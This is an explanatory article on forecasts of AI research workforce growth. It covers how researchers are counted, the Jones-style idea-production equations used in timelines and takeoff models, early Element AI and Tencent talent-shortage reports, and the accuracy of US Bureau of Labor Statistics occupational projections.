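# Forecasts of AI research workforce growth and their assumptions

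## What the forecasts count and how headcount enters a model

Forecasts of AI research workforce growth estimate how many people will work on artificial intelligence. Governments, consultancies and technology companies publish them in talent reports, often to find out whether employers will be able to fill their vacancies. Forecasters of AI progress need them too, because more researchers should get more research done. A timelines model, which forecasts when AI will reach a stated capability, often includes the number of researchers. So does a takeoff model, which forecasts how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the research themselves.

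Estimates of the present AI workforce differ by orders of magnitude, mostly because of differing definitions rather than measurement errors. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a data brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that about 519,000 people build AI systems in the United States. Under CSET's older definition, the figure is nearly 28 million. BetaKit reported that the Montreal company Element AI had found 477,956 people in the AI industry worldwide in 2020, of whom one percent, or fewer than 5,000, worked in research.

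### Four populations

Strictly speaking, an AI researcher is someone whose job is to develop or study AI methods. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so forecasters instead count people who publish AI papers, people in AI jobs, all employees of frontier companies (those that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), or only the research staff at those companies.

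Authors are the easiest to count, because conferences and preprint servers publish their names. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, followed everyone who posted computer-science papers on arXiv, a server where researchers put papers online before or instead of formal publication. Their categories add up to about 156,000 authors in 2021 and 309,000 in 2025, but this increase only roughly measures growth in the workforce. More than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025, though some presumably went on doing research. Roughly three-quarters of the people who first appeared in arXiv's computer-science section between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so many of the newcomers were new to arXiv but not to research. Teams also grew, from 2.6 authors per paper in 2010–2012 to 4.75 in 2023–2025, which puts more names on the same number of papers.

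An extra author also adds less than a full unit of work. When Li and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, newcomers in 2025 averaged a third of a paper each, while authors active in both years averaged almost a whole one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had raised the same objection to its own early estimate, noting that author totals do not measure how much research the authors do. MIRI's total also depended heavily on whether it counted language processing, machine learning and computer vision as AI.

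The larger gap in author lists is at companies, where an engineer who spends a year speeding up training runs and publishes nothing does not appear in them. It is also hard to tell how many of the listed authors work in industry. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorted 33,061 AI papers posted on arXiv in 2024 by the authors' affiliations and found 15,027 from universities alone, 1,902 from industry alone and 6,412 from both together. The affiliations for the other 9,720, about five times the industry-only total, were unresolved.

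Some counts include only leading researchers. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* used the 955 people who wrote the 190 papers chosen for oral presentation at a 2022 conference as a proxy for the top 2 percent of AI researchers, then traced their careers through LinkedIn and personal websites. This method works well for showing where leading researchers studied and where they went afterwards. It cannot measure growth, because the conference organisers set the number of talks.

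Counts of people in AI jobs come from online profiles and job advertisements. People on LinkedIn describe themselves, so the total rises both when someone enters the field and when someone already employed starts describing their work as AI. The counts also depend heavily on who is included. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* cites Element AI's figure of about 22,000 researchers with doctorates and the Chinese company Tencent's figure of 200,000 to 300,000, which also included industry practitioners.

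Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated the number of AI developers from job advertisements. Experts read 1,023 US postings and marked those whose duties contributed directly to the technical development of AI systems. The team used these labels to write rules that labelled another 50,000 postings, then trained a classifier on the result and ran it on all US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. They converted postings into headcount separately for each occupation. If 52 percent of postings for data scientists were AI development jobs, they counted 52 percent of employed data scientists as AI developers. They concede that nobody has tested this step directly for AI roles. It probably overestimates headcount when a field is growing, because new vacancies will involve more AI work than existing jobs. Their definition also includes some project managers, so even the narrow count of 519,000 is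 much broader than a count of researchers.

Company headcount means all employees at a given date, including sales, legal and operations staff. The figures come mostly from the companies themselves and the press. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collects them in a public database and tries to count only full-time, permanent staff, which excludes workers such as part-time data contractors. Comparisons between companies are rough. The database covers only the main AI division at Google but the whole firm at OpenAI, including support staff whose Google counterparts work outside that division. A company that outsources a task also looks smaller than one that does it in-house. When Epoch AI calculated revenue per employee, it found that staff figures appear less often than revenue figures, so the latest headcount figure may be well out of date.

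The relevant population for a model of AI progress is research staff, meaning the people who do AI research or the engineering for it, but outsiders have the least data on this group. Epoch AI defines its staff field only as "the number of employees or staff". Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, took headcounts for four AI companies from the commercial database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff either. They assumed that the research share of each company stays constant over time. If so, research staff grow at the same rate as total headcount, and the missing breakdown does not affect the growth estimate.

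The assumption that research staff grows in proportion to total headcount now looks doubtful. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related work had risen within a year from 17 to 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. If a company with 1,000 employees, 400 of them in research, doubled its headcount and only a tenth of the added staff were researchers, its research staff would grow by just 25 percent, to 500. Job postings are weak evidence about hires, but the shift toward sales is clear enough that forecasts should not treat headcount growth as growth in research staff without justifying it.

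### Growth factors, and people against hires

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. A workforce that doubles annually has a growth factor of 2, and one that grows 10 percent a year has a factor of 1.1. Modellers mostly use the natural logarithm of the factor, called the log growth rate, because log rates add across years. The log growth rate is 0.69 for a yearly doubling and 0.095 for 10 percent growth. Dividing 0.69 by the log growth rate gives the doubling time, which is one year for the first workforce and a little over seven for the second. Over five years, the first workforce multiplies by 32 and the second by 1.6, so even a small disagreement about the factor greatly changes the projected headcount.

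The number of arXiv authors in computer science as a whole grew by a factor of 1.98 in four years, or about 19 percent a year. According to Li and colleagues, the number of authors in AI-related categories grew faster than that of all computer-science authors between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, by about 0.09 a year in log terms. The choice of population therefore affects both the headcount and its growth rate. According to VentureBeat's (2019) account of Element AI's 2019 report, the number of authors at leading AI conferences had risen 19 percent in a year, while the number of self-described AI professionals on LinkedIn had risen 66 percent.

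All these figures are stocks, meaning the number of people at a given date or active in a given year. Hires are a flow, a number of people per year, and the stock changes each year by net hiring, which is hires minus departures. On arXiv, the inflow of new and returning authors between 2021 and 2025 was about 240,000, but the stock rose by only 153,000 because many others dropped out. If net hiring stays constant, the growth rate falls. A company of 1,000 with net hiring of 500 people a year grows by a factor of 1.5 in its first year, 1.33 in its second and 1.25 in its third. To double in size every year, it would have to double its net hiring every year.

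Job postings measure the stock of workers even less directly, because they record hires that employers hope to make. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single listing may produce one hire, ten or none. The 331,445 AI development postings that Rathinam and Kinoshita counted in the US for 2025 therefore cannot simply be added to their figure of 519,000 workers to give a total for 2026. Many of the hires will also have replaced people who left, or will have been people who already held such jobs.

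### The idea-production equation

Most models that use a researcher count pass it through a formula from growth economics, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. In its simple form it reads:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · L^λ

S is software efficiency, the amount of AI capability that a given amount of computing power yields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so S rose by the same factor. The left-hand side, dS/dt, is the improvement in S per unit of time. L is research labour, usually a number of people. The equation here omits a constant that multiplies the right-hand side to adjust the units.

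The labour exponent λ (lambda) determines how much research output rises when more people are added. If λ is 1, doubling the number of people doubles the rate of progress, while at 0.5 it takes four times as many people to double it. λ is an elasticity, so one percent more labour raises the rate of improvement by λ percent. Economists expect a value below 1 because people who work in parallel duplicate work and get in one another's way. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call this the "stepping on toes" effect and give the example that ten people working for one month will normally achieve less than one person working for ten months.

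The difficulty exponent β (beta) sets how much harder progress becomes as it accumulates. Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, written g_S:

g_S = S^(−β) · L^λ

When β is above zero, a fixed team improves software by a smaller percentage each year, because S has grown and the easy improvements have already been made. If β is zero, the percentage stays constant.

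How fast, then, does software improve in the long run if the workforce keeps growing at a constant rate g_L? Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the derivation, which takes three lines. Take logarithms of the last equation:

ln g_S = λ · ln L − β · ln S

Differentiate with respect to time, remembering that the derivative of a logarithm is a growth rate:

rate of change of ln g_S = λ · g_L − β · g_S

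In a steady state progress neither speeds up nor slows down, so the left-hand side is zero, and therefore:

g_S = (λ/β) · g_L

The state is stable. If software improves faster than this rate, the right-hand side of the middle line is negative and progress slows. If it improves more slowly, progress speeds up.

The result depends only on how fast the workforce grows, not on its size. Under this equation, a company with 10,000 researchers and no new hiring would see its percentage rate of progress decline towards zero, while a company with 100 researchers that kept growing would not. A forecast of slower hiring therefore implies slower progress, unless something else makes up for it.

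Suppose L has been doubling every year, a log growth rate of 0.69, and its growth then falls to 10 percent a year, a log rate of 0.095. Steady-state progress slows by a factor of 0.69/0.095, or about seven, whatever the exponents are, because λ/β is the same before and after and cancels.

The slowdown is gradual, though, and its pace does depend on the exponents. If both are 0.5, a value chosen purely for easy arithmetic, S doubles annually while the workforce does. Five years after hiring slows, S is still growing about 35 percent a year. After ten years the rate is about 23 percent, and it continues to fall toward 10 percent. For a ten-year forecast, the sevenfold figure overstates the effect of a hiring slowdown.

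### Estimating the exponents

Forecasters also use the steady-state result to infer the ratio λ/β from past growth. If g_S = (λ/β) · g_L, then this ratio, which economists call the returns to research effort and write as r, equals past software growth divided by past growth in researchers. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and consider it fit for rough estimates. It can mislead when λ is small or the inputs have not grown steadily. It also yields only the ratio, so a modeller who needs the separate exponents has to take one of them from another source. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, starts from a value for λ and calculates the difficulty exponent, β, from published estimates of the ratio.

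A forecast can be badly wrong if it estimates r from one population and then projects the growth of another. Suppose software efficiency has doubled every year. A forecaster will calculate r ≈ 4 if they measure research labour by the number of arXiv authors, which doubles about every four years, and r = 1 if they use the headcount of a company that doubles yearly. Either estimate can produce a coherent forecast if the forecaster projects the same population used to calculate it. But anyone who multiplies the r = 4 from the author data by the growth rate of company headcount will predict that software efficiency improves sixteenfold a year, even though it has only been doubling. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures of research input often grow far faster than broad ones when a field is new, because they start from a lower base.

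They also report that in many of the fields they studied, no measure of research input improved the equation's fit to the data over a version with λ = 0, in which the number of researchers makes no difference. This doesn't show that researchers have no effect, because workforce, computing power and software have tended to rise together, and the data series are too short and noisy to separate their effects easily. Still, the exponents used to turn a headcount forecast into a progress forecast come partly from judgement.

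### Adding experiment compute

Researchers on AI need computers to test their ideas, and the equation so far has none. The usual remedy is a second input, experiment compute, which is the computing power a company spends on research experiments as distinct from final training runs and serving customers:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · L^α · C^ζ

C is compute and ζ (zeta) its exponent. The labour exponent now carries the letter α, the notation of METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa for an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The same three lines of algebra as before give the steady state:

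g_S = (α · g_L + ζ · g_C) / β

Each input now contributes its growth rate times its exponent, so if α is small next to ζ, a change in headcount growth has little effect on the total. Suppose compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year (a log rate of 0.96) and headcount growth slows as before from a yearly doubling to 10 percent a year. Steady-state progress then falls by about 59 percent if α is 0.75 and ζ is 0.25, and by about 17 percent if the two exponents are swapped. Kwa assumes that α makes up between 0.12 and 0.35 of the sum of the two exponents, which puts his model near the second case.

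Leaving compute out also distorts estimates of r from past data. If growth in compute produced part of the progress, the naive method overestimates r by attributing that part to researchers. Eth and Davidson, whose argument relies on estimates of r based on numbers of researchers, acknowledge this problem. They note that recent software gains came while computing power was growing fast, and might have been much smaller without that growth.

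In most such models, the number of researchers over time is an input that the modeller sets, not something the model computes. Kwa's note, for example, specifies human labour year by year. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, labour in Tom Davidson's economic growth model also follows a path set from outside, but the model computes investment, computing power and the degree of automation. Events inside such models, such as a boom in revenue, therefore do not make companies hire more people.

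Multiplying powers of L and C implies that more of one input can always make up for less of the other. With equal exponents, doubling compute offsets halving the research staff, however small that staff already is. If people and compute cannot easily replace each other, the scarcer one limits progress, and doubling the research staff with no extra compute for their experiments would add little.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily research labor and compute can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two replaced each other readily when they measured compute as a raw quantity, but hardly at all when they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based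 on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

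## The first counts of AI talent and the shortage claims, 2017 to 2020

The first widely quoted counts of AI talent came from two companies. Element AI, which sold AI software and services to businesses, gave a rough estimate in 2017 and published a Global AI Talent Report in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Tencent published a white paper in December 2017. Both companies argued that employers could not find enough people, and neither was trying to forecast AI progress.

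### Tencent's 300,000

Tencent Research Institute's *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), a global AI talent white paper written with the recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin, put the world's AI talent at about 300,000 people, 200,000 of them in industry and 100,000 at universities. The institute identified 367 universities with AI research and estimated they had about 6,000 scholars and more than 70,000 master's and doctoral students. An unspecified "other" category makes up the rest of the 100,000.

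For industry, the white paper gives detailed numbers only for start-ups. It lists about 78,700 employees at 1,078 American AI start-ups and about 39,200 at 592 Chinese ones. These appear to be whole payrolls. The institute later divides the American total by type of work, with 17,900 people in basic infrastructure such as chips, 29,400 in core technology and 31,400 in applications. These groups add up to the full 78,700, with no separate category for staff such as those in sales or accounts. More than half of the 200,000 is therefore company headcount, not a count of AI jobs, let alone of researchers.

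The institute also estimated the size of AI research and development teams at large technology companies. It put Google's team at 1,500 to 2,500 people, Microsoft's and IBM's at 1,000 to 1,500 each, and Baidu's, Tencent's and Facebook's at 500 to 1,000 each. The six teams together had 5,000 to 8,500 people, at most about 4 percent of the industry total.

Later coverage dropped these distinctions. The Verge, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Tencent Says There Are Only 300,000 AI Engineers Worldwide*, called all 300,000 "active researchers", although the figure included students. The demand figure also grew, from "on the order of a million" (百万量级) worldwide in the white paper to industry needs that "number in the millions" in Chen's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*. IEEE Spectrum's *Feeding Frenzy for AI Engineers Gets More Intense* and CSET both repeated the larger figure,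 though CSET warned that the field had no commonly accepted way to define an AI expert or to measure supply and demand.

Even the figure of one million is poorly supported. The white paper does not explain how it reached the worldwide figure, and it also claims a gap of at least one million in China alone. Its bibliography includes a newspaper article whose headline gives China's yearly talent gap as one million, which may be the source of the number.

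BOSS Zhipin's own data are hard to reconcile with a gap of one million. The white paper's index of supply against demand, in which a value below 1 means too few candidates, was close to balance in 2017, at 0.98. It fell to about 0.6 only after the analysts removed nearly three in ten job seekers, whom they judged too far from what employers wanted. The index combines several indicators, but if it were a plain ratio of candidates to openings, a gap of one million at 0.6 would require 2.5 million openings, whereas China's AI start-ups had 39,200 employees.

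### Element AI's three methods

Element AI based its first estimate, "fewer than 10,000 people", only on a search for people who had been active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years, according to a Bloomberg account carried by IndustryWeek. For its 2018 report, the company searched LinkedIn instead. It counted only people who had a doctorate, a profile that mentioned AI and a specific concept such as deep learning, and experience with Python, TensorFlow or Theano, the programming tools then common in the field. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI* reports that the company found 22,064 people, of whom 3,074 were looking for work.

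The count also filtered candidates by the date of their doctorate, but the two press accounts contradict each other about how. BetaKit reported that candidates had to have earned the degree no later than 2015, so that they would have some work experience. Bloomberg reported that they had to have earned it since 2015, and that dropping the restriction raised the count to at most 90,000. Bloomberg's version fits the numbers better, although BetaKit's gives a sensible reason for the filter. If the filter had excluded only recent graduates, some 68,000 people would have had to finish AI-related doctorates in about two years, whereas Tencent estimated 20,000 graduates a year worldwide, including master's students. Under either account, this one filter changed the total by a factor of four.

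Element AI also ran a stricter search for people who named specialised software such as Torch or Caffe, to exclude those using AI as a buzzword. It found 6,138 people, of whom 1,735 (28 percent) said they were available, compared with 14 percent in the broader group. The share of people open to offers does not seem to measure scarcity, since it would imply that the specialists were easier to hire, which nobody in the industry was claiming. Many people who are open to offers probably already have jobs.

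LinkedIn also missed most of China. The 2018 search found 413 qualified people there, fewer than in Switzerland, according to country figures published by FactorDaily. Element AI acknowledged that its data favoured Western and English-language sources.

Other search methods gave quite different totals. According to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*, the Silicon Valley company Diffbot used its own software to search the whole web in 2018 and reported 720,325 people with machine-learning expertise. This total was larger than Element AI's 90,000 or Tencent's 300,000, even though machine learning is only one branch of AI, because Diffbot counted anyone with the skill and did not require a doctorate.

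The LinkedIn count rose to 36,524 in the second report, which Element AI (2019) announced. The company called these people "qualified AI specialists", whereas it had previously referred to researchers with doctorates. It also extended its survey of published authors from three conferences to 21 and found 22,400 people. About 4,000 of them had done work with a notable impact on the field, according to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*.

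The third report, Element AI (2020), broadened the definition much further by adding machine-learning engineering, technical implementation and data architecture, the jobs needed to turn a laboratory result into a product. This brought the total to 477,956, with research making up one percent. BetaKit reported that 61 percent worked in productization and 38 percent in engineering. Element AI also switched from conferences to arXiv to measure the research community, because limited conference places hide some of the field's growth.

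### Which comparisons are like for like

MacroPolo's *The Talent* criticised most attempts to map AI talent for showing only a single moment. Element AI published estimates in three consecutive years but changed its method each time, so most of the differences between its figures are not evidence of growth.

| Comparison | Change | Same method? |
|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, 2018 report to 2019 report (5,400 to 22,400) | 4.1 times as many | No: three conferences, then 21 |
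| Conference authors, 2017 to 2018, within the 2019 report | up 19% | Apparently yes |
| Conference authors, 2015 to 2018, within the 2019 report | up 36% | Apparently yes |
| LinkedIn specialists, 2018 to 2019 (22,064 to 36,524) | up 66% | Only if the search filters stayed the same |
| AI talent, 2019 to 2020 (36,524 to 477,956) | 13 times as many | No: many more occupations |
| Researchers in Canada, 2018 to 2020 (1,154 to 367) | down 68% | No: people with doctorates and AI skills, then people in research jobs |

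The figure for AI researchers in Canada fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2020 because the definition changed. The 2018 figure covered people with research training, whatever their job, while the 2020 figure covered people employed to do research. The American figure fell from 9,010 to 1,600 for the same reason.

The 19 percent rise in conference authors does not appear to have the same flaw, even though the survey went from three conferences to 21. A rise of 19 percent to 22,400 implies about 18,800 authors in 2017, far more than the 5,400 in the previous year's report, so Element AI must have recounted 2017 with the wider set of conferences. The 36 percent rise since 2015 implies about 16,500 authors that year. Growth therefore averaged 11 percent a year over the three years and sped up in the last of them.

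The 66 percent rise on LinkedIn is much less reliable. Some of it will have come from people adding AI to their profiles, and the date restriction may have produced more. If Bloomberg described that restriction correctly and Element AI kept it, the first search covered people who graduated in 2015, 2016 and 2017, and the second added those who graduated in 2018. The total would then have risen by a third even if the number of new doctorates had been the same each year. The 14,460 additional people would also have been only 16 percent of the 90,000 the company found without the restriction.

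The same press release gave growth rates of 11 percent a year for the conference figure and 66 percent for the LinkedIn figure. Over five years, the first rate would produce 1.7 times as many researchers and the second nearly 13 times as many.

### Later counts

Counts from the following years mostly fall between these two rates. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* also used LinkedIn, but it counted people in research roles at five American companies who listed machine learning as a skill. Their number rose by 27 percent between June 2019 and June 2020. This is a better measure than Element AI's because it tracked the same employers throughout, although it still relies on how people describe themselves. The industry's AI publications did not increase, so a count of papers would not have shown the hiring.

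Measured growth is much faster when counting arXiv papers instead of conference authors. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, from Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, counted 5,478 AI papers on arXiv in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, an increase of about 45 percent a year. That is four times the rate for conference authors between 2015 and 2018. But the arXiv figures count papers rather than researchers, and some of the rise will have come from established researchers who were new to arXiv. The conference measure, in turn, is held down by the limited number of conference places. Using a broader database, the AI Index found that conferences worldwide published only 9 percent more AI papers in 2019 than in 2010. The true growth rate for researchers probably lies in the wide range between the conference and arXiv rates.

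Conference attendance is no substitute for a count of authors. Attendance at nine large AI conferences almost doubled in 2020 because the pandemic had moved most of the conferences online, where anyone with an internet connection could join.

Li and colleagues' count of computer-science authors on arXiv grew about 19 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, about the same rate as Element AI's count of conference authors in 2018. AI authors probably grew faster, at near 30 percent a year if their lead over computer science as a whole matched its longer-run average. The growth that Element AI recorded was therefore not a brief spike, although the later figure covers a much larger group, including many people who would never have had a paper at a leading conference.

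### Forecasts and claims of shortage

The talent reports contain far more claims about current shortages than forecasts. In 2019 Element AI's chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, said that supply "does not yet come close to meeting the demand". Later counts of researchers cannot confirm or refute this, because they measure only supply. According to VentureBeat, Element AI measured demand by job listings on sites such as Indeed, but listings cannot be compared directly with the total number of workers.

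Gagné made one forecast with a date. In February 2018 he told Bloomberg that new university courses in data science and AI would gradually ease the shortage, but that this would take at least three to four years, until 2021 or 2022 at the earliest. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) still found that American demand for AI talent appeared to be growing faster than the supply trained in US colleges, though it cautioned that it could assess demand only to a limited extent. This is consistent with Gagné's forecast, but he had given only an earliest date, so a longer shortage could not have proved him wrong. In 2020 he predicted standardised tools, more specialised roles and a boom in less technical jobs for people who understood AI, but gave no numbers or dates.

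Tencent and BOSS Zhipin fitted a time-series model to several years of data to forecast China's AI job market in 2018. Read literally, their white paper projected that hiring demand would grow by 180 percent (280 percent at the upper end) and the supply of candidates by 120 percent (with a range of 100 to 170 percent). They expected the number of AI companies to rise by only 20 percent. They conceded that supply was harder to predict than demand, since government policy and private training courses could both increase it.

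These growth rates describe activity on one recruitment app, BOSS Zhipin, which launched in July 2014. Some of the rise in vacancies and job seekers since 2015 may reflect more people using the app. The forecast defines supply as people looking for AI jobs through the app, so only the platform's own figures for 2018 could test it, not counts of authors or LinkedIn profiles.

The white paper's longer-term argument compared 20,000 graduates a year with demand for about a million people. At that pace, going from 300,000 people to one million would take 35 years, even if nobody left. But employers also hire people from other technical jobs, and the white paper reports that the number of people moving into AI this way in China rose by 36 percent in 2017. CSET's recent estimate of 519,000 people building AI systems in the United States alone also suggests that employers hire more than new graduates,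 although CSET and Tencent define the workforce differently. University output may well limit the number of researchers with doctorates, but it is a poor guide to how fast companies can fill engineering jobs.

Pay gives mixed evidence on how severe the shortage was. According to the white paper, advertised salaries for AI jobs in China averaged 25,800 yuan a month in 2017 and had been rising by nearly 8 percent a year, a modest rate for a market in which vacancies had almost doubled within a year. But the share of AI vacancies requiring three years' experience or less also rose by 9.5 percentage points in a year, to 30.4 percent, which would have pulled the average salary down. Employers who lower their requirements are usually having trouble hiring, so the shortage was probably real, though much smaller than a million people.

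### The conflict of interest

Element AI had a commercial reason to make talent look rare, as Bloomberg pointed out when the 2018 report appeared. A company that believes only Google or Facebook can hire good AI staff is more likely to pay a firm like Element AI to do the work. A year later, VentureBeat wrote that the shortage had helped drive demand for products like those Element AI had just begun selling to businesses.

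Gagné replied that the company wanted to show how bad the shortage was so that governments and universities would put more effort into training. "The talent shortage is real," he said, adding that it was holding back Element AI's own growth. This is plausible, since a company that sells AI work has to hire people to do it. But a company appealing for public money has another reason to stress scarcity. By then, the Canadian government had pledged $125 million to a national AI strategy, partly to address the talent gap.

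Element AI's totals rose with every report, and in 2018 it disclosed a ceiling of 90,000 that weakened its own headline. The company does not seem to have been trying to make talent look scarce. But its claim of a shortage hardly changed as the counts rose. Gagné called the 66 percent increase in specialists dramatic and said in the same statement that supply was nowhere near demand.

Tencent's white paper raises the same concern. BOSS Zhipin makes its money from recruitment, and the paper ends by recommending more university places, subsidies for hiring AI staff and tax relief for AI companies. Element AI's 2019 press release lists Tencent among its investors, so the two publishers' agreement that talent was scarce is weaker support than two independent findings would be. Measuring the shortage would have required counting vacancies that asked for the qualifications held by people in the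 talent pool.

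## Job projections by statistical agencies and consultancies, 2014 to 2026

Official statisticians start from the whole economy rather than the AI industry. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead in about 800 occupations. The closest to AI researcher, which is not on the list, is "computer and information research scientists" (computer research scientists for short), who study fundamental problems in computing. The Bureau was publishing projections for them before the first AI talent reports appeared, and some of those projections have now reached their final year.

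### How the Bureau projects an occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections*, a chapter of its methods handbook, describes six steps. First, the Bureau estimates the size of the future labour force from the Census Bureau's population projections and trends in how many people of each age, sex and ethnic group work or look for work. Second, it uses a model of the whole economy to project GDP from that labour force, assuming full employment in the final year. Third, it divides GDP among the products that consumers, companies, governments and foreign customers will buy.

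The fourth step converts these purchases into the output of each industry:

g = D(I − BD)^(−1) e

Here e lists final purchases of each product and g is the output of each industry. The matrix B gives the amount of each product that an industry uses per dollar of output, D gives the share of each product that each industry makes, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds what companies buy from one another. If people buy more cars, for example, the steel industry's output also rises because carmakers buy steel.

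In the fifth step, the Bureau projects employment in each industry from its output. It uses past data to estimate how total working hours depend on output, on wages relative to prices, and on a time trend that represents technological change. The last step divides each industry's jobs among occupations. Leaving aside the self-employed, whom the Bureau handles separately, employment in an occupation is:

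E = Σ N_i · s_i

An occupation's employment in an industry equals the industry's total employment multiplied by the occupation's share of those jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, software publishers employed 2,900 computer research scientists, or 0.44 percent of their workforce. If the industry grew by 10 percent over a decade and the share stayed the same, it would employ 3,190 of them. If the share also rose to 0.55 percent, it would employ almost 4,000.

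Projecting the shares requires a lot of judgement. The Bureau's economists read articles, interview experts and look at past data and outside projections. They consider whether an industry will change what it makes, outsource work, become more productive, move tasks from one occupation to another or replace people with machines. The shares in an industry must add up to 100 percent, so raising one means lowering others.

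The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), which covers 2025–35, assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. The Bureau concedes that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster. It says the projections are "not intended to be a forecast" and instead describe what would happen under its assumptions.

The Bureau expects AI to increase demand for computer research scientists, but it adjusts its projections for such effects conservatively. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the Bureau's employment figures would not change, because output would rise along with output per worker. Uneven gains would move jobs between industries, but the Bureau has no data to project those gains. Its figures therefore leave out the possibility that matters most to takeoff models, that AI systems will take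 over much of the research.

### Successive editions

The table below covers seven editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. The first comes from the National Science Board's *Bureau of Labor Statistics projections of occupational employment* (2018). The careers website CareerPlanner reposted the 2016–26 projections in *Job Outlook for: Computer and Information Research Scientists*. Two other careers websites reposted only the growth rates, for 2019–29 in Career Cornerstone's *Career Path Forecast* and for 2022–32 in CareerFitter's *Computer and Information Research Scientist*. The Bureau's occupational profile, *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, covers 2024–34, and an earlier version covers 2023–33. The latest figures come from the Bureau's *Fastest growing occupations*.

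| Edition | Jobs in first year | Projected jobs in final year | Growth over the decade | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–24 | 25,600 | 28,300 | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| 2016–26 | 27,900 | 33,300 | 19% | 1.8% |
| 2019–29 | – | – | 15% | 1.4% |
| 2022–32 | – | – | 23% | 2.1% |
| 2023–33 | 36,600 | 46,000 | 26% | 2.3% |
| 2024–34 | 40,300 | 48,300 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 2025–35 | 38,600 | 47,000 | 21.8% | 2.0% |

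The workforce would take 30 years to double at even the fastest of these rates, but it doubles every year in some timelines models. The Bureau's final-year figures rose between the first and last editions mostly because it started from more jobs. That starting number rose by 51 percent, while the factor by which the Bureau multiplied it rose by 10 percent.

The projected growth rate peaked in the 2023–33 edition and has since fallen, despite the boom in AI investment. The starting job count also fell by 1,700 between 2024 and 2025. That drop may be noise, because the employer survey behind most of the count had a standard error of 3.7 percent for this occupation in 2023, or about 1,300 jobs.

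### How the projections compared with employment

The Bureau projected 28,300 computer research scientists for 2024 but later counted 40,300. Employment grew by 57 percent (4.6 percent a year) instead of the projected 10.5 percent (1.0 percent a year). The occupation added 14,700 jobs, more than five times the projected 2,700.

The 2016–26 projection is also too low, because the 2025 count was already 5,300 above the 33,300 projected for 2026.

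An older projection was slightly too high. In its 2010–20 profile, the Bureau projected growth from 28,200 jobs to 33,500. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021*, which reports the Bureau's employer survey, lists only about 30,800. The survey leaves out the self-employed, and its totals for 2016, 2023 and 2025 were 1,300 to 1,400 below the Bureau's full count. Adding that difference gives roughly 32,000 jobs in 2021, still fewer than the Bureau had projected for 2020.

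Much of the rapid growth after 2014 made up for an earlier fall, from 28,200 jobs in 2010 to 25,600 in 2014. Growth averaged 2.6 percent a year from 2010 to 2024, not far above the rates projected in recent editions. The 2014–24 projection was badly wrong, but its error may exaggerate how much the Bureau usually underestimates growth in this occupation.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics evaluates its projections by comparing them with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 found that the Bureau was more accurate in 475 detailed occupations and the naive model in 345, a success rate of 58 percent, the same as for 2012–22. The Bureau also correctly projected whether occupational groups would grow or shrink 86 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) likewise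 found that the Bureau projected broad trends fairly accurately, but that its accuracy had not improved over time.

The evaluation gives no separate result for computer research scientists, but the published figures allow the same test. These scientists made up 170 of every million workers in 2014. The naive model would have predicted no change by 2024, while the Bureau projected a rise to about 177. The actual figure was about 237, so the Bureau's projection was closer than the naive model's but included only about a tenth of the rise.

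The Bureau's projection was too low mainly because it underestimated computer research scientists' share of total employment. It also underestimated growth in total employment, which was 12.9 percent over the decade against a projected 6.5 percent, but this explains little of the error. With the correct total and the same projected share, the Bureau would have projected about 30,000 computer research scientists, still more than 10,000 too few.

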